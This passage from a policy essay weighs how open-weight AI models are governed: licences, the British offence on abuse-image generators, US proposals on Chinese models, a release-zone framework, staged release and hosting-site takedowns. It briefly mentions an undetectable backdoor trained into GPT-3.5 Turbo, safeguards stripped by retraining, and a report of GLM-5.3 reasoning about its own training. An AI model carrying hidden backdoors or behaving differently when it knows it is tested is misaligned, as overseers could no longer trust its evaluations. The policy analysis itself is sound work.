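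A company may reasonably avoid a market where it can't predict its legal position, but a licence that excludes European users doesn't make the models safer. It takes away European researchers' right to test and repair them, while someone who intends to misuse them can ignore the licence and download a copy elsewhere.

A restriction like this may also disqualify a developer from the AI Act's open-source waiver. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a licence doesn't count as open source under the Act if it leaves out the right to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The Commission accepts narrow terms that forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and LexBlog adds that a developer may verify users' identities for security reasons. A developer could therefore keep the waiver if it checks who downloads its model, but not if it forbids them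 to redistribute it.

Licences are difficult to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese organisations allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload altered versions. A licence is more useful against a company with a reputation and assets to lose than against an anonymous person who has a copy of the model.

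### The British offence and lawful testing

British law already banned AI-made child abuse images, but not the models that people customise to make them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it could apply to a small LoRA add-on as well as a complete image generator.

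The offence doesn't cover a general-purpose generator just because someone could misuse it. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers". This protects companies from prosecution for what strangers do with their models but gives them no new reason to make those models safer.

The offence does suit the evidence about customised models. According to the factsheet, one web page linked to models that depicted 128 named victims. Once the offence is in force, police could charge someone who has such a model without proving that the person used it to make a picture. They would still have to identify people who take care to stay anonymous.

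It isn't clear whether the offence is in force yet. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but ministers set the starting dates for most of it. In August, the official text still marked this offence as not in force. But DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's guide to the changes, lists provisions on image generators among those that have started.

The Act also lets a minister authorise organisations, such as AI companies and child-safety charities, to test whether a generator can make abuse images. Under the earlier law, a developer that ran such a test on its own model risked committing a crime, as the technology news site DIGIT explains. Authorised testers could measure directly what Creţu and colleagues had to estimate with pictures of children wearing glasses.

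Testing under this provision is voluntary. Critics quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* want the government to make it compulsory for developers. Their argument is good because developers with weak safeguards have little reason to volunteer. Authorised testers would also need to test a retrained copy of an open generator.

Other British rules cover the sites where people share pictures. In November 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed tougher measures against child abuse material, including AI-made material, with fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Such measures could limit the spread of this material whichever model made it. They will work less well if sites rely on lists of known images, because a new AI-made picture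 isn't on any list until someone reports it.

### American advice and proposals

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended collecting evidence about the risks and acting if the evidence justified it. President Biden had requested the advice in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

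The advice suited the evidence at the time, when studies had found little added risk from open models in most areas. But monitoring can provide only partial evidence, and a warning may come too late.

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had shifted to Chinese models, and officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using them. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. The chairs' examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative.

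The chairs have a reasonable case about hidden faults, because testers are unlikely to find a backdoor like the one Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. An agency that runs a power grid therefore has good reason to care who trained its model. However, anyone who alters and republishes an American model could hide the same kind of fault in it, so the agency would also need to check where its copy came from.

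The proposals would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts, and they could make some defensive work harder. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in. A federal contractor in the same position would need an American open model of similar ability, or a closed model whose provider gives access to verified defenders.

The Take It Down Act of 2025, a federal law, addresses a proven harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies to the publisher and the platform, whether an open or a closed model made the image.

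### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

China's main rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 addresses this gap, but it is voluntary.

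The framework's central recommendation is to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Before release, a developer should consider where people might use the model, who might misuse it and what a well-resourced attacker could make it do by retraining it. The developer should weigh these risks against society's ability to cope, which depends on safeguards such as cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

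The result puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because even an altered copy would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

This approach lets a developer release more as society's defences improve. But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be for an open model, and it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and one that wanted to release it could choose the more permissive zone.

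Tse and colleagues also say that auditors should have full access to a model's weights and internal workings, so that they can measure what tampering could do. With this access, auditors of a multimodal model could retrain copies and test them with pictures and recordings. Developers' public reports rarely describe such tests.

Technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view. Their *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists full-access audits and careful selection of training data among the most important measures. These ratings were the staff's best guesses in August 2025. The institute had also helped with O'Brien and colleagues' study of data filtering. Rosati and colleagues have since raised doubts about how long the protection from filtering lasts.

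The framework concludes that no substantial evidence shows open release worsening loss of control. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence is thin, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in it because it publishes open models. Apollo Research found that one of these models, GLM-5.3, sometimes reasoned about its own training. This doesn't contradict the framework, since a closed model could do the same.

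The framework asks developers to state whether they monitor a model's full reasoning or only its final answers. This would help outsiders judge how likely a developer is to notice such a problem before release.

### How staged release works

Staged release gives people access to a model gradually, so that the developer can stop if it finds a serious problem. Thinking Machines describes several stages, which a developer need not follow in this order:

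1. Trusted defenders use the model through a monitored service. They learn what it can do to their own systems and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations this kind of early access to Claude Mythos Preview.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the provider's machines. They can build tools to detect misuse, and the provider can see how training changes the model while still being able to withdraw access.
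3. Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings. They learn how easily its safeguards come off and how dangerous it is without them.
4. The public uses a monitored service. The developer sees what kinds of misuse people attempt and how well the safeguards work.
5. The developer publishes the weights. From then on, it has to rely on outside reports and on the altered copies that people choose to share.

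Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave some defenders time to prepare, but it couldn't stop someone from later publishing the hacking version that Hugging Face took down.

Developers will probably underestimate misuse if they judge it from the public stage, because people with the worst intentions tend to avoid a service that keeps records. Suppose 20 out of a million users would seriously misuse a model, but 18 of them wait for the downloadable version. The developer would see only two cases and underestimate the problem by a factor of ten. A lot of misuse at this stage is therefore a strong reason not to publish the weights, but very little misuse is only a weak reason to publish them.

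Another objection is that the developer chooses its own testers. It can pick ones who are unlikely to cause trouble, limit what they publish and decide when they have tested enough. Thinking Machines, for example, chose Inkling's outside testers and summarised their results itself. Someone has to choose the testers, since giving everyone early access would defeat the purpose of staged release, but a government institute could do it instead and set the conditions for each stage before testing begins.

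Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose requiring all developers of advanced models to show that a model is safe enough before widening access to it. This would reduce the advantage of skipping stages of a release, but only if the main countries that produce open models adopted similar rules.

Stages also have to be short enough to be useful. Open models are often only a few months behind closed ones, so if a developer spends a year on testing, a rival may publish the weights of an equally capable model first. Defenders would still benefit from what they learned, but holding back the developer's weights would then prevent little harm.

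### What hosting sites can do

After release, sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai have more control over a model's spread than its developer does. They can check who downloads a file, require warnings, and search for and remove forbidden models. These measures don't affect copies people already have, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread.

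Suppose people download an abusive model 100 times a day, and the site hosting it removes it after ten days. By then it has been downloaded about 1,000 times, compared with 36,500 times in a year without the removal. If someone then uploads the model to another site, where it gets a third as many downloads a day, the year's total will be about 12,800, so the removal will still have prevented almost two thirds of the downloads.

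After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media found thousands of the banned models on Hugging Face, which shows that the effect of one site's ban depends on what other sites host. Sites could block some of these copies by sharing the digital fingerprints of files they remove. This would catch identical copies, such as the re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not altered ones, because even a small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint.

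The British Act protects a host that unknowingly stores a child abuse image generator, as long as the host removes the file promptly once it finds out. This is reasonable for a site with millions of files, and it gives the site a strong reason to respond to reports but less reason to search for such models before anyone complains. Methods that identify abusive add-ons from their weights could make searching practical, and lawmakers could then fairly expect more of large sites.

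A site loses little by banning a model made to produce sexual pictures of a particular person without their consent, because such a model has no obvious legitimate purpose. It is harder to decide what to do about models that can have both legitimate and criminal uses, such as abliterated text models. Hugging Face has kept many of these while removing one marketed for hacking. That approach is defensible, although a publisher can avoid attention by describing a model more carefully.
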